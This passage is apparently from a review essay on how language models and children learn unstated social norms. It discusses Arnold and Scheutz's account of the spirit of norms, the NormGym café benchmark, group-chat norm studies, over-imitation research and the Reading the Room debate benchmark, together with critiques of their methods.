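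The two sets of findings are compatible because the questions differ. A model may recognise that refusing a torn shirt defeats the purpose of a returns policy and still think, as some human employees would, that a customer service agent has no authority to make exceptions. So a refusal is not good evidence that a model has misunderstood the rule's purpose.

### Why praise and blame do not carry the reason

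The cashier who serves the diabetic customer first can explain why, but someone who knows only which customers got scolded would not know the reason. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue that this is a basic limit on learning norms from approval and disapproval, which need not show why people enforced a norm in one case but not in another. They call what is missing the spirit of the norm, meaning the mostly unstated criteria for following it as circumstances change.

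One of their examples is an unattended plate of cookies with a sign that reads "Take One". On a literal reading, the person who invited everyone could carry off the dish with all the remaining cookies after each colleague had taken one, and would technically not have taken more than one cookie.

Suppose a learner has watched twenty people each take one cookie and get a friendly nod, and one person take three and get a frown. Both "leave enough for others" and "never pick up more than one cookie" fit these responses. Taken literally, only the first rule forbids carrying off the dish, but nobody has done that yet.

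People also tend to respond less clearly when someone obeys a norm's wording but defeats its purpose. Arnold and Scheutz describe a shopper in the "12 items or less" lane whose twelve items are all giant cases of bottles. The people behind may roll their eyes, but nobody can point to a violation, so the learner gets the weakest feedback in the cases where it needs feedback most. Similarly, people who keep waiting in line when the fire alarm goes off break no rule, but Arnold and Scheutz call their behaviour "not compliant but oblivious".

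Arnold and Scheutz support their position with scenarios rather than an experiment. The main ones involve robots in a grocery store, at a pedestrian crossing and in a hospital. One includes a real incident in Pittsburgh, where a delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user's way off the road. They ask rhetorically whether a robot would need 100 or 1,000 comparisons to learn "wait for your turn". The scenarios show what a learner could get wrong, but not how often actual systems make such mistakes.

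Arnold and Scheutz propose combining data with common-sense inference, in four steps. An agent would learn to recognise a kind of situation, then which norms apply in it, then which to follow when they conflict, and finally how to reach its goals within those norms. The first step requires abstraction. People ask for directions in hotel lobbies and by text message, and these situations may have in common only that one person wants to know something and another may be able to tell them. Arnold and Scheutz think only the last step has been solved. They want the agent to store its norms explicitly, so that people can question and correct them.

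Their narrower claim, that praise and blame alone don't identify the reason for a verdict, is convincing. If two purposes predict the same responses to every observed case, those responses can't favour either. Their broader claim, that a purely data-driven system can't capture the spirit of a norm, looks weaker now. The models in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* were sensitive to purposes, although nobody had given them a separate store of norms. But they learned from far more than praise and blame, including huge amounts of text in which people explain and argue about rules. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that training on people's written reasons helped GPT-4o more than training on their yes/no answers, though this wasn't true of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

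### Purposes are uncertain too

A learner that relies on purposes has to infer them, and a few examples may fit several. The frown at the person who took three cookies is compatible with at least three purposes, which lead to different exceptions:

| Purpose of "Take One" | A second cookie once everyone has had one | One for a colleague who missed the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure that everyone gets a cookie | allowed | allowed |
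| Stop people from eating too much sugar | forbidden | allowed |
| Thank the people who came | allowed | forbidden |

Lawyers face a similar problem when they reason from past decisions, because they must choose the principle that connects those decisions. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the nature of language probably makes this difficulty unavoidable. Stating a rule's purpose may not remove the difficulty. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), language models judged whether behaviour complied with various rules. One rule required an AI system to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit". For this rule and four others, the models' disagreement was at or near its highest when nobody told them how to interpret the wording. Narrow and broad readings of the same rule could also produce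 opposite verdicts.

As this objection shows, purposes don't remove the need for evidence. They can reduce it, though, because many logically possible rules serve no purpose that anyone is likely to have. A newcomer who guesses that the bus rule is about smell, for example, can ignore the driver's uniform. If the guess is wrong, the newcomer might confidently drop a condition that matters.

Exceptions can also provide evidence about purposes. Suppose a newcomer at the deli thinks the queue exists either to give everyone an equal claim or to keep people from interrupting the cashier. Customers are equally likely to wait their turn under either purpose, so seeing them wait doesn't help the newcomer choose between the two. Then a customer who received the wrong sandwich walks straight to the counter, and nobody objects. If this would happen 80% of the time under the first purpose and 20% under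 the second, the exception favours the first by 4 to 1. A learner that discards exceptions as noise would lose this evidence.

### Norms with arbitrary content

Some norms have a purpose that doesn't determine their content. People keep to one side of the road to avoid collisions, but either side would serve that purpose, so a newcomer can learn which one to use only from examples or instructions. When a norm is deliberately arbitrary, knowing its purpose may not help at all.

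A learner that expects every norm to have a useful purpose may also invent a purpose. Suppose a host asks a guest to take off her shoes. The guest assumes this is to keep the floor clean, so she keeps her shoes on because they are new and clean. If the host regards bare feet as a sign of respect, the guest has broken the norm while believing she was serving its purpose.

The usual reply is that even an arbitrary convention has a general purpose, which is to get everyone to do the same thing. Knowing that purpose can help a learner judge exceptions. A driver in a hurry should not use the wrong side of the road, because nobody would expect it, but an ambulance may, because its siren warns people. This reasoning works less well for norms about shoes, where a learner would do better to follow what people do and ask why.

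### Excusing too much

Almost anyone who wants to break a rule can say that it wasn't meant for them. Arnold and Scheutz cite the sociologists Sykes and Matza, who described five ways offenders justify themselves, such as claiming that nobody gets hurt. A robot that accepts reasons for exceptions could be talked into accepting bad ones. Arnold and Scheutz want it to adapt to larger purposes without giving in to every rationalisation, but don't explain how it would tell the two apart.

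Some evidence suggests that language models can be too lenient as well as too strict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models judged whether behaviour broke rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. They were less likely to find a violation when they saw a rule with the rest of the rules than when they saw it alone. Many of the largest changes involved style rules, such as being concise, but a rule about respecting the letter and spirit of instructions was also affected. Some of this leniency may be correct, because a rule about brevity should sometimes give way to a more important one, but the mere presence of other rules shouldn't excuse a violation.

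The "what if everyone did this" test is a partial safeguard. A customer who says "I only have a quick question" would delay you by ten seconds, but if 20 people could make the same excuse during your wait, you would lose more than three minutes. The test should count everyone who would use the excuse, including those who would lie. If real emergencies occur once in 200 waits and ten times as many people would claim one, the average delay at the deli is still three seconds, but if everyone would claim one, the queue would no longer exist.

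Strictness can also be part of a norm's purpose. Queues are useful partly because people know what to expect and don't have to argue over whose need is greatest. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigid rules may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. People who reason about purposes would still uphold the rule in 90 of Jin and colleagues' 148 cases.

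An exception can also mislead people who see it. Arnold and Scheutz point out that when a store lets one person cut the line, other customers may conclude that they can cut too. A newcomer who sees the diabetic customer go first but doesn't hear why may decide that the deli has no queueing norm. If the cashier says "he needs sugar urgently", the same incident becomes evidence that the deli has a norm with an exception for urgent need.

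## NormGym: language models facing an unknown norm

People can often use a rule's purpose to judge whether an exception is justified, but some norms have no purpose that a newcomer could guess. For example, a café might expect everyone to leave through the left door. Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether language models can learn such norms by joining a community and observing it.

### Two hundred steps in a café

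NormGym shows the café from above as a grid of squares. Between six and ten agents, including the newcomer, walk around it one square at a time or wait. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step and 5 for each collision. If it breaks the norm, it loses 20 points, as many as it can earn from both goals. Agents can make forbidden moves, but a red cross that everyone can see then marks them for one step.

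The newcomer knows that a norm may apply but not what it is. At each step, the language model receives an image of the café and a text listing everyone's position. It replies with an action, its belief about the norm in ordinary words, and a confidence score. Planning programs control the other agents. One agent ignores the norm so that the newcomer can observe violations, and the others follow it.

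After 200 steps, the model can no longer change its belief. It then takes three tests in the same café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in a building it has never seen, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm, so a planner that doesn't know the norm always fails. A model could avoid violations by standing still, so the main measure, joint success, requires it to reach both goals without any violations.

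The 50 norms belong to four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left at the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door, blue by the right door |

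The agents' shirt colours mark three social groups, so the last example gives each group its own rule, much like the parochial norms on the island.

Nine of the 50 norms concern exits. Suppose the newcomer sees an orange agent leave through the bottom door and get a red cross. Five of the nine norms would explain this. Two more agents then leave without a penalty:

| Norm that explains the first penalty | Green agent leaves by the right door | Orange agent leaves by the left door |
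|---|---|---|
| Everyone must use the left door | ruled out | – |
| Everyone must use the right door | still fits | ruled out |
| Nobody may use the bottom door | still fits | still fits |
| Orange left, green bottom, blue right | ruled out | – |
| Orange right, green left, blue bottom | ruled out | – |

A learner that knew the nine candidates could therefore identify the norm from three exits, but it would need the two without a penalty. If agents of every colour got red crosses at the bottom door, the first three norms in the table would still fit.

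The language models have to come up with candidate norms themselves, without a list. However, they can choose some of their own cases, which the passenger on the bus could not easily do. For example, a model can test the bottom door by walking through it, at the risk of losing 20 points.

### Why the norms are "silly"

The norms in NormGym are "silly rules", a term from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018). A rule is silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. A dress code is silly, but a speed limit is not, because it makes accidents less likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

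The main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers. The community mocks the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers. On nine trips, the men carried 402 arrows but used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that copied only the steps that make an arrow fly better would leave out much of what the men do and break the group's norms.

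Silly rules may also help a group survive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups whose members don't know how many of the others will punish violations, and silly rules give them more chances to find out. Groups with many silly rules that were easy to keep up were more likely to survive an unfounded loss of confidence in punishment, and they broke up sooner when there really were too few punishers. But groups with many silly rules collapsed if the rules were too burdensome to keep up.

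Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a related benefit when agents have to learn to punish. Their simulated agents gathered berries. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later. A taboo on that berry helped the agents avoid it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped them learn more quickly and reliably to punish violations and avoid forbidden berries, probably because it gave them more practice.

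Li and colleagues use silly rules for a different reason. A language model could keep quiet in a simulated library because it has read about libraries, without learning anything from the people there. But it is unlikely to have read that agents in a particular café may move only on even-numbered turns. *Reading the Room* uses invented norms for the same reason.

This prevents a model from recalling the answer, but its training text can still mislead it. A model trained on descriptions of straight queues, for example, may be slow to recognise one that zigzags. The benchmark also doesn't measure how well models learn norms whose purpose they could guess, which may be easier to learn.

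### How often the models succeeded

| Newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new building | Goals reached, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

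Four smaller models with open weights never exceeded 4% joint success.

A model that has learned a norm could still fail because it misreads the grid, plans badly or breaks the norm anyway. To separate these problems from failures to learn, Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm before testing it. Its joint success in the café rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so not having learned the norm well enough accounted for about 47 of the 56 percentage points it had been missing. They made this comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Opus 5 reached nearly all its goals, which suggests that navigation wasn't its main problem either.

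The models scored only slightly lower when tested in a new building. Claude Opus 5 passed 83 of 150 tests in the café and 77 of 150 elsewhere. Each norm supplies three tests in each setting, all based on the same belief, so a difference of six tests is too small to mean much. Even Claude Opus 5's lead of 17 tests over GPT-5.6 Sol in the café is only moderately strong evidence that it is better at this task. A belief such as "leave by the left door" also makes sense in a bank. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score on access norms fell from 69.4% to 44.4%, perhaps because some of its beliefs described particular squares in the café.

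The models did well on different kinds of norm. In the café, Claude Opus 5 scored 66.7% on queue shapes and 30.3% on allocation norms, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.8% and 48.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every test of a procedure norm. Procedure norms often depend on the turn number or on an agent's earlier moves, so the learner has to compare several steps to detect them.

The human figure of 88% counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, so about four people tried each of the 25 norms. If each person had the same chance of solving any norm, and solving one meant passing all its tests, a 41% chance would be enough for at least one of four people to succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88). So the result shows that people can solve most of these tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but it doesn't show that the average person does better than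 Claude Opus 5.

Li and colleagues also trained programs of two designs by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. The better design reached only 12.7% joint success in the café. Without penalties for violations and collisions, both designs reached nearly all their goals there. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the tests they only waited. They seem to have learned that moving was risky, but not which moves to avoid.

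### Learning from one's own violations and from others'

To track the models' learning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each model's belief matched the true norm at every step. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then levelled off before they were fully correct. These models kept breaking the norm and getting penalties, so they still had evidence to learn from.

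A model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most of the human participants, by contrast, said they had relied mainly on watching others or equally on both kinds of evidence.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed by step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model revised its belief only at step 96, when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

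Every violation in NormGym draws a penalty, so any one of those 173 moves was enough to refute the belief. Even a learner that expected penalties for only one violation in twenty should have given up the belief, because the chance of seeing 173 violations without a penalty would then be 0.95¹⁷³, or about 1 in 7,000.

The models' limited memory can't fully explain this failure. Each model's prompt covered only the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which the model itself had broken the norm. But the other agents made about three of these moves per step, so the model nearly always had new evidence against its belief.

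The way the prompt presents evidence may explain more of it. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the prompt describes the violation in text and the memory records it. When another agent breaks it, the only sign is a red cross in the current image. The memory lists where the others were, but not whether they were penalized, unless the model mentioned it in its own reasoning. The models may therefore have learned more from their own violations partly because the text described those much more fully. Listing everyone's penalties in the text would test this.

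A model can also reasonably respond somewhat differently to the two kinds of evidence. A penalty for a move the model thought was safe shows that its belief is wrong or incomplete. An unpunished move by someone else is usually what the model already expected, so it should rarely change the belief. This reasoning doesn't apply to the 173 moves, which were forbidden under the model's belief.

An agent that ignores other agents misses a lot of evidence about a norm. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents to predict which behaviour their group would punish. The group earned the most when every agent learned from all the punishments in the community. When agents learned only from punishments they had witnessed directly, the group earned less, but still more than a group without this kind of learning.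 Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the norm was harder to learn from fewer examples.

Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer could learn from compliance alone, but it started with a list of candidate rules and a program that checked each one against what it saw. NormGym's models had to generate the candidate rules and check them without that help. A model might generate a good rule but never check it against the other agents' behavior.

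### Rules the community didn't have

Li and colleagues also split the models' final beliefs into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's beliefs, 43% were spurious, meaning the true norm neither stated nor implied them. Another 29% repeated the instructions, such as the one to avoid collisions. In one run, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added that agents had to leave by a certain route and keep certain areas clear.

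These extra rules probably result from ignoring compliance. A model that avoids an area for no reason never receives a penalty for doing so. It could discover its mistake by watching others walk through the area, but that evidence hardly changes its beliefs.

The extra rules can't have hurt performance much in the tests, since Claude Opus 5 had the highest joint success of any model. But Li and colleagues want newcomers to learn to enforce norms as well as comply with them, and NormGym measures only compliance. When norms are enforced, as at Sulc's crossing, extra rules would lead to false accusations.

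People can learn how to enforce norms by watching others. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (Désilets, Brisson and colleagues, 2026), 314 Canadians said how they would react to various norm violations. They then saw 22 reactions by other people to a different set of violations. Fifteen of these reactions were the same kind of punishment, such as gossip. When the participants judged the original violations again, they chose that punishment more often than before. They may partly have been guessing what the researchers wanted, but they did extend the pattern to violations for which they had seen no reactions.

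Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol had learned norms or was just imitating what everyone did. They chose eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit. In some runs these agents always used the same exit, and in other runs they paused after every step. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms. It did worse on the two that forbade leaving by a particular door, and in one of these it took the pauses to mean that agents were queueing and giving way to each other.

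This is some evidence against simple imitation, but joint success is a poor measure of imitation. A model that copied the pauses could still get a perfect score, because it would arrive later without breaking any norm. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the added habit for the norm. However, they tested only norms that were already easy for the model, and none involved queue shapes.

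### Training a small model

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with a separate version for each family. Each training example was a single moment from a recorded run, and the model had to choose a permitted action, judge whether another agent's move broke the norm, or pick the norm from a list.

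| Training | Joint success | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing a permitted action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging other agents' moves | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing actions and judging moves | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The best result, 13.7%, corresponds to 7 of 51 tests. The model did learn the exercises. When it trained only on judging moves, its accuracy on unseen norms rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, where guessing would give 50%. But this improvement hardly carried over to the café, where the model also had to collect evidence, form a belief and act on it. Even after training, its beliefs barely changed in response to what other agents did.

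Some of the improvement may be unrelated to norms, because the models trained to choose actions also reached their goals more often. The models that learned to choose actions or pick the norm had first imitated successful runs. The version that only judged moves had not, so its 0% is weak evidence about the value of learning to judge others. With such a small model and so few successes, the results don't show whether similar training would help a larger one.

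### Learning from others in a group chat

Models seem to learn more from others when the community is a group chat. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave models 38 chats in which the other members followed an unstated norm, such as answering yes/no questions with a single word. The model had to write the next message. It had received no sanctions, so it could learn the norm only from the others' behaviour.

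With ordinary instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the norm in 37% of the chats. When the prompt included a hint that there might be a repeated pattern or norm, this rose to 84.2%. Claude Fable 5, which Li and colleagues did not test, improved from 47.4% to 81.6%, but GPT-5.5 barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the answers and may have favoured its own.

NormGym's instructions also mention that a norm may apply, so a missing hint can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 24.0% there. The chats were easier in other ways, because their norms were familiar styles of conversation, the model could read the whole chat before answering, and it had to comply only once. A model that complies 84% of the time would comply on all of three independent occasions only about 59% of the time.

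In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) let the chat continue and had other members react when the model broke the norm. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or otherwise backed down after 84.3% of these reactions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7%. For both models, the more examples of the norm they had seen before their first violation, the less often they broke it afterwards. The correlations were modest (−0.33 and −0.24), and a model that takes longer to break the norm may simply have understood it better from the start. Four open-weight models showed no such relationship.

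The chats also show that a model's habits can keep it from following a local norm. On average, the six models followed the norm 99% of the time in groups that used informal address, but only 64% in groups that used formal address. Models that struggle in NormGym can therefore learn something from other members of a group, at least when the evidence is text and the norm is not too far from what they would do anyway.

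### How NormGym differs from a real community

Li and colleagues give the example of a care robot learning the unwritten rules of a common room. NormGym is simpler because its norms don't change during a run, all but one of the other agents follow them, and every violation leads to an immediate penalty that everyone can see. If a penalty came ten steps late, the newcomer would also have to work out which move had caused it. If people objected to only one violation in five, as on the bus, a single unpunished move would no longer refute a belief.

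Other features of the test may make the models look worse than they are. The models had a short memory, saw others' penalties only in the image, and could write no more than about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) per reply. By the autumn of 2026, companies had also released stronger models than those tested. Running Claude Opus 5 again with a written record of all 200 steps, including everyone's penalties, would show how much of the difficulty comes from the interface.

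## A debate community: telling the norm from habits

Claude Opus 5 finished NormGym believing in several rules that the community didn't have. Children pick up unnecessary steps in a similar way. Suppose an adult taps a transparent box three times with a stick, then opens a door at the front and takes out a sweet. Children can see that the taps do nothing, but many tap the box anyway before opening the door. Psychologists call this over-imitation, which means copying parts of someone's behaviour that neither the task nor a norm requires. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, researchers first saw it in 3- and 4-year-olds with a transparent puzzle box, and later in adults. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip any steps they recognise as irrelevant to getting the reward.

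### Why children copy pointless acts

A child might tap the box because she thinks tapping helps release the sweet, or because she thinks people are supposed to open such boxes that way. Her reaction to someone who gets the sweet without tapping could help separate these explanations. She might object if she thought tapping was a norm, even though the box opened, but if she only thought it was useful, she has just learned that it isn't and has no reason to complain.

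*Reading the Room* favours the second explanation, citing research in which children copied unexplained acts because they inferred that the acts were norms. This inference is often sensible, because customs such as clinking glasses before drinking also have no visible effect. But adults also do pointless things out of habit or by mistake, so a child who copies everything will wrongly treat some of these as norms.

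Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged 5 to 8 on five tasks that used familiar objects and required little causal reasoning. The children copied many unnecessary acts, and older children copied more. This is hard to explain if over-imitation comes from not understanding how objects work. The older children also copied more from an adult in the room than from one on video, which suggests a social motive. However, they copied more when the adult made no eye contact, so they didn't need a signal that the adult was teaching them.

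If children copy pointless acts for a reason, they should copy less when they lose something by it. Keupp and colleagues found this with preschoolers in 2016, and *Reading the Room* uses their result as evidence that children are selective. But *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* notes that children sometimes perform redundant acts despite instructions and incentives not to. Preschoolers also give up stickers to copy gestures that look like a ritual, although they skip other gestures that would lose them just as many.

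Adults aren't always selective about what they copy either. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment copied irrelevant acts at high rates, which is consistent with fairly indiscriminate copying. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, in *‘Over-imitation’*, conclude from a decade of research that copying irrelevant acts is flexible and depends on the context. People can be selective but often aren't, so it would be unfair to expect a language model to ignore every habit.

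### A debate with a hidden entry condition

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues test whether language models can tell a community's norm from its members' habits. Two agents running on GPT-5 nano debate 50 difficult multiple-choice questions. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, joins them. Each agent answers a question and then revises its answer over three rounds of discussion.

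The members follow a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message. When the newcomer's latest message obeys the norm, the newcomer receives the members' answers and reasoning, which help it answer more accurately. Otherwise it receives only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches the members at first and takes part more often as the questions go on.

The refusal shows that something was wrong but not what. Wynn and colleagues chose it because people also often punish violations with silence or avoidance. Other reactions can also show what the group would have accepted. In an example from Jacniacki and Bilski, a group of friends prefers jokes to sympathy after bad news, and may turn a newcomer's earnest reply into a joke.

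The 48 norms are silly rules, like those in NormGym. Researchers originally wrote most of them to test whether models follow instructions, such as "write fewer than 30 words" or "start with a greeting". Ten use invented words. For example, members may have to begin each message with "gramblix" or write "drendal" instead of "and".

### Memory alone and four added modules

Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten debates. The newcomer rarely followed the norm, even when it was Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. They conclude that a newcomer needs a normative module, a separate component that looks for the norm and edits the newcomer's messages to fit it.

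But the comparison changes the instructions as well as the architecture. The instructions for the newcomer with memory alone don't mention a norm. They tell it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others won't engage. The instructions for three of the four modules say that the members follow a hidden norm or criterion. A hint of this kind helped Gemini 3.1 Pro a great deal in the group chats of *LoSoNA*, so a newcomer with memory and the same hint would be a better baseline.

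The modules make different assumptions about how to find a norm:

| Module | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Rewrites the newcomer's draft to match the members' messages | Examples are enough, and nobody has to state the rule |
| Infer and edit | Summarises the members' rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit it | The rule is visible in what members do |
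| Theory of mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm is and whether that member is teaching or enforcing it, then combines the estimates | Members' behaviour reveals their beliefs about the norm |
| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal | The norm is what separates accepted messages from refused ones |

Direct edit did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer and edit varied widely with the model that ran it, from 63% with Gemma 4 31B to 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If the published averages give equal weight to every module and model, the theory-of-mind and contrastive modules had a combined average of about 48%. Direct edit has an advantage because it can reproduce a pattern without describing it, whereas infer and edit fails whenever its summary is wrong.

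The kind of norm mattered as well. The categories below overlap.

| What the norm required | How often messages followed it |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Inserting an invented word or placing something at a fixed point | about 45% |
| Using something at least a given number of times | 42% |
| Controlling the whole message, for example its length | 32% |
| Replacing a word with an invented one | 30% |
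| Using something exactly a given number of times | 17% |

Some of these failures probably have little to do with learning norms. A model may correctly infer that it must use the word "true" exactly twice and still use it three times. Giving the modules the norm, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Sol, would show how much of the difficulty lies in following it.

Other differences are harder to explain in this way. With direct edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when that was the norm. The two norms should be equally easy to follow, so a model that had learned that every member opens with the same odd word should have done about equally well on both.

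With the contrastive module, the same model scored 79% on including a star symbol and 0% on including a star emoji. The 0% may be partly due to the module's instructions, which call for plain text without special characters when it edits a message, even though 16 of the 48 norms require a symbol or emoji. The model sometimes didn't follow this instruction, since it scored 79% on the star symbol, but it may have followed it in other cases.

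### When members have habits of their own

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. Every member might include a lightning bolt because the norm required it, while one also included a star out of habit. A newcomer that left out the star would still receive an answer. The habits came from the same list as the norms, so nothing about the star itself marked it as optional.

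The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm. Module-model combinations that followed the norm more often also copied more habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The theory-of-mind and contrastive modules, which were designed to attend to sanctions, copied habits less but still copied them.

The comparison between habits and the norm is less striking than it seems, because the measure counts any message that contains at least one habit. Suppose the members have three habits and a newcomer copies each one 30% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a message contains at least one habit is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the newcomer follows the norm 60% of the time, it will appear to copy habits more often than it follows the norm, even though it is twice as likely to include the required feature as any particular habit.

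Some habits also appear by chance. One habit was using the word "side" at least once, which a model might do without seeing anyone else do it. A fair estimate of copying would subtract the rate at which the same newcomer uses the word in a community without that habit.

The link between following the norm and copying habits can also be explained by differences in ability. A module that can't reliably insert a lightning bolt can't reliably insert a star either, so weaker modules will score low on both. Comparing how selective two modules are would require measuring how often each copies a habit relative to how often it follows the norm.

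The test also had no penalty for copying. If a newcomer isn't sure whether the lightning bolt or the star is required, including both guarantees an answer and adds only one character. A learner that understood the situation perfectly might do the same, so its messages alone don't show whether it believes the star is required.

The rules that three modules wrote down are better evidence. In a community whose norm was the lightning bolt, the theory-of-mind module wrote that every response must also contain a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It also gave the symbols purposes, with lightning bolts for paragraphs and stars for secondary points. Where the norm was a star, the contrastive module wrote that all responses must include "velmish" and didn't mention the star. An infer-and-edit module did slightly better in a community with a light-bulb norm. It listed both the light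 bulb and a star as expected in responses, but wrote only that members "frequently" used the word "side".

Wynn and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common each error was. But the overall results show a similar pattern. Descriptions that captured the true norm more accurately were not associated with less copying of habits, though the theory-of-mind and contrastive modules again did somewhat better than infer and edit.

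### Could the evidence separate a norm from a habit?

Suppose the norm is the lightning bolt, Member A likes stars and Member B often writes "side". The newcomer might see these messages:

| Sender | Lightning bolt | Star | "Side" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | no | answer |
| Member B | yes | no | yes | answer |
| Newcomer | no | no | no | refusal |

The newcomer left out both the lightning bolt and the star, so comparing that message with Member A's doesn't show which omission led to the refusal. Comparing the two members' messages shows that the norm is to include the lightning bolt, the only element in both. Member B left out the star and still got an answer, and Member A left out "side".

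So watching the two members was enough to tell the norm from their habits, as long as they didn't share a habit. It would not be enough if both used stars, or if one picked up the other's star during the debate.

The contrastive module focuses on the less useful comparison. Its instructions call for systematic differences between the members' messages and the newcomer's refused ones, and every habit is such a difference. But they also tell the model to prefer the minimal rule and, when it revises a rule, to check that every member's message satisfies it. A model that did this check would have dropped the star. The instructions made the task harder than necessary, but the module still missed a contrast it was told to look for.

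The theory-of-mind module had a different problem. It must estimate what each member believes, but it receives the members' messages without the senders' names. It is also instructed to look for something that every member's message contains and the newcomer's messages lack. This works only while the newcomer is breaking the norm. Once the newcomer starts including the lightning bolt, it no longer fits that description, and the module may abandon a correct rule. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such a difference can be inappropriate when the newcomer already complies.

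A newcomer can also separate norm from habit by experiment. Suppose it has been including a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish" in its messages, and knows that only one is required. It could send a message with just the first two. An answer would mean that the required item is one of those two, and a refusal would mean that it is one of the others. A second message with just one of the two remaining candidates would identify it. In the worst case, the newcomer would miss the others' reasoning in two rounds out of about 150.

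None of the modules plans such tests. Each edits every message to comply as well as it can, so a module that includes all four features keeps receiving answers and never gets evidence that three are unnecessary. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should determine whether a response would still have been sanctioned without a given behaviour. They leave open how a newcomer should choose between watching and taking part.

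Like language models, young children can give more weight to what members do than to how they react. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* found that a group's actions outweighed a reaction signalling what people ought to do.

### Making the habits expensive

If newcomers copy habits only because copying has no drawback, they should stop when it uses up limited space. To test this, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the members habits that take many words. One member might open with a Shakespearean sonnet, another with a series of alliterative sentences from A to Z, and another might set out at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module were given the limit. At eight words a line, a fourteen-line sonnet takes 112 words, which leaves 88 for the question and the norm.

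Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half in all four modules. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the habits but stopped following the norm and doing the task. They take this as evidence that the earlier success was indiscriminate imitation.

This explanation is possible, but the test both made the easy habits demanding and introduced a word limit. A limit could lower performance even in a community without habits, because it leaves a small model less room to reason about a difficult question. If the limit cut messages off, it would also remove their endings, and four of the 48 norms require a particular ending. Running the test with the same limit and either no habits or only easy ones would show how much of the fall the limit causes.

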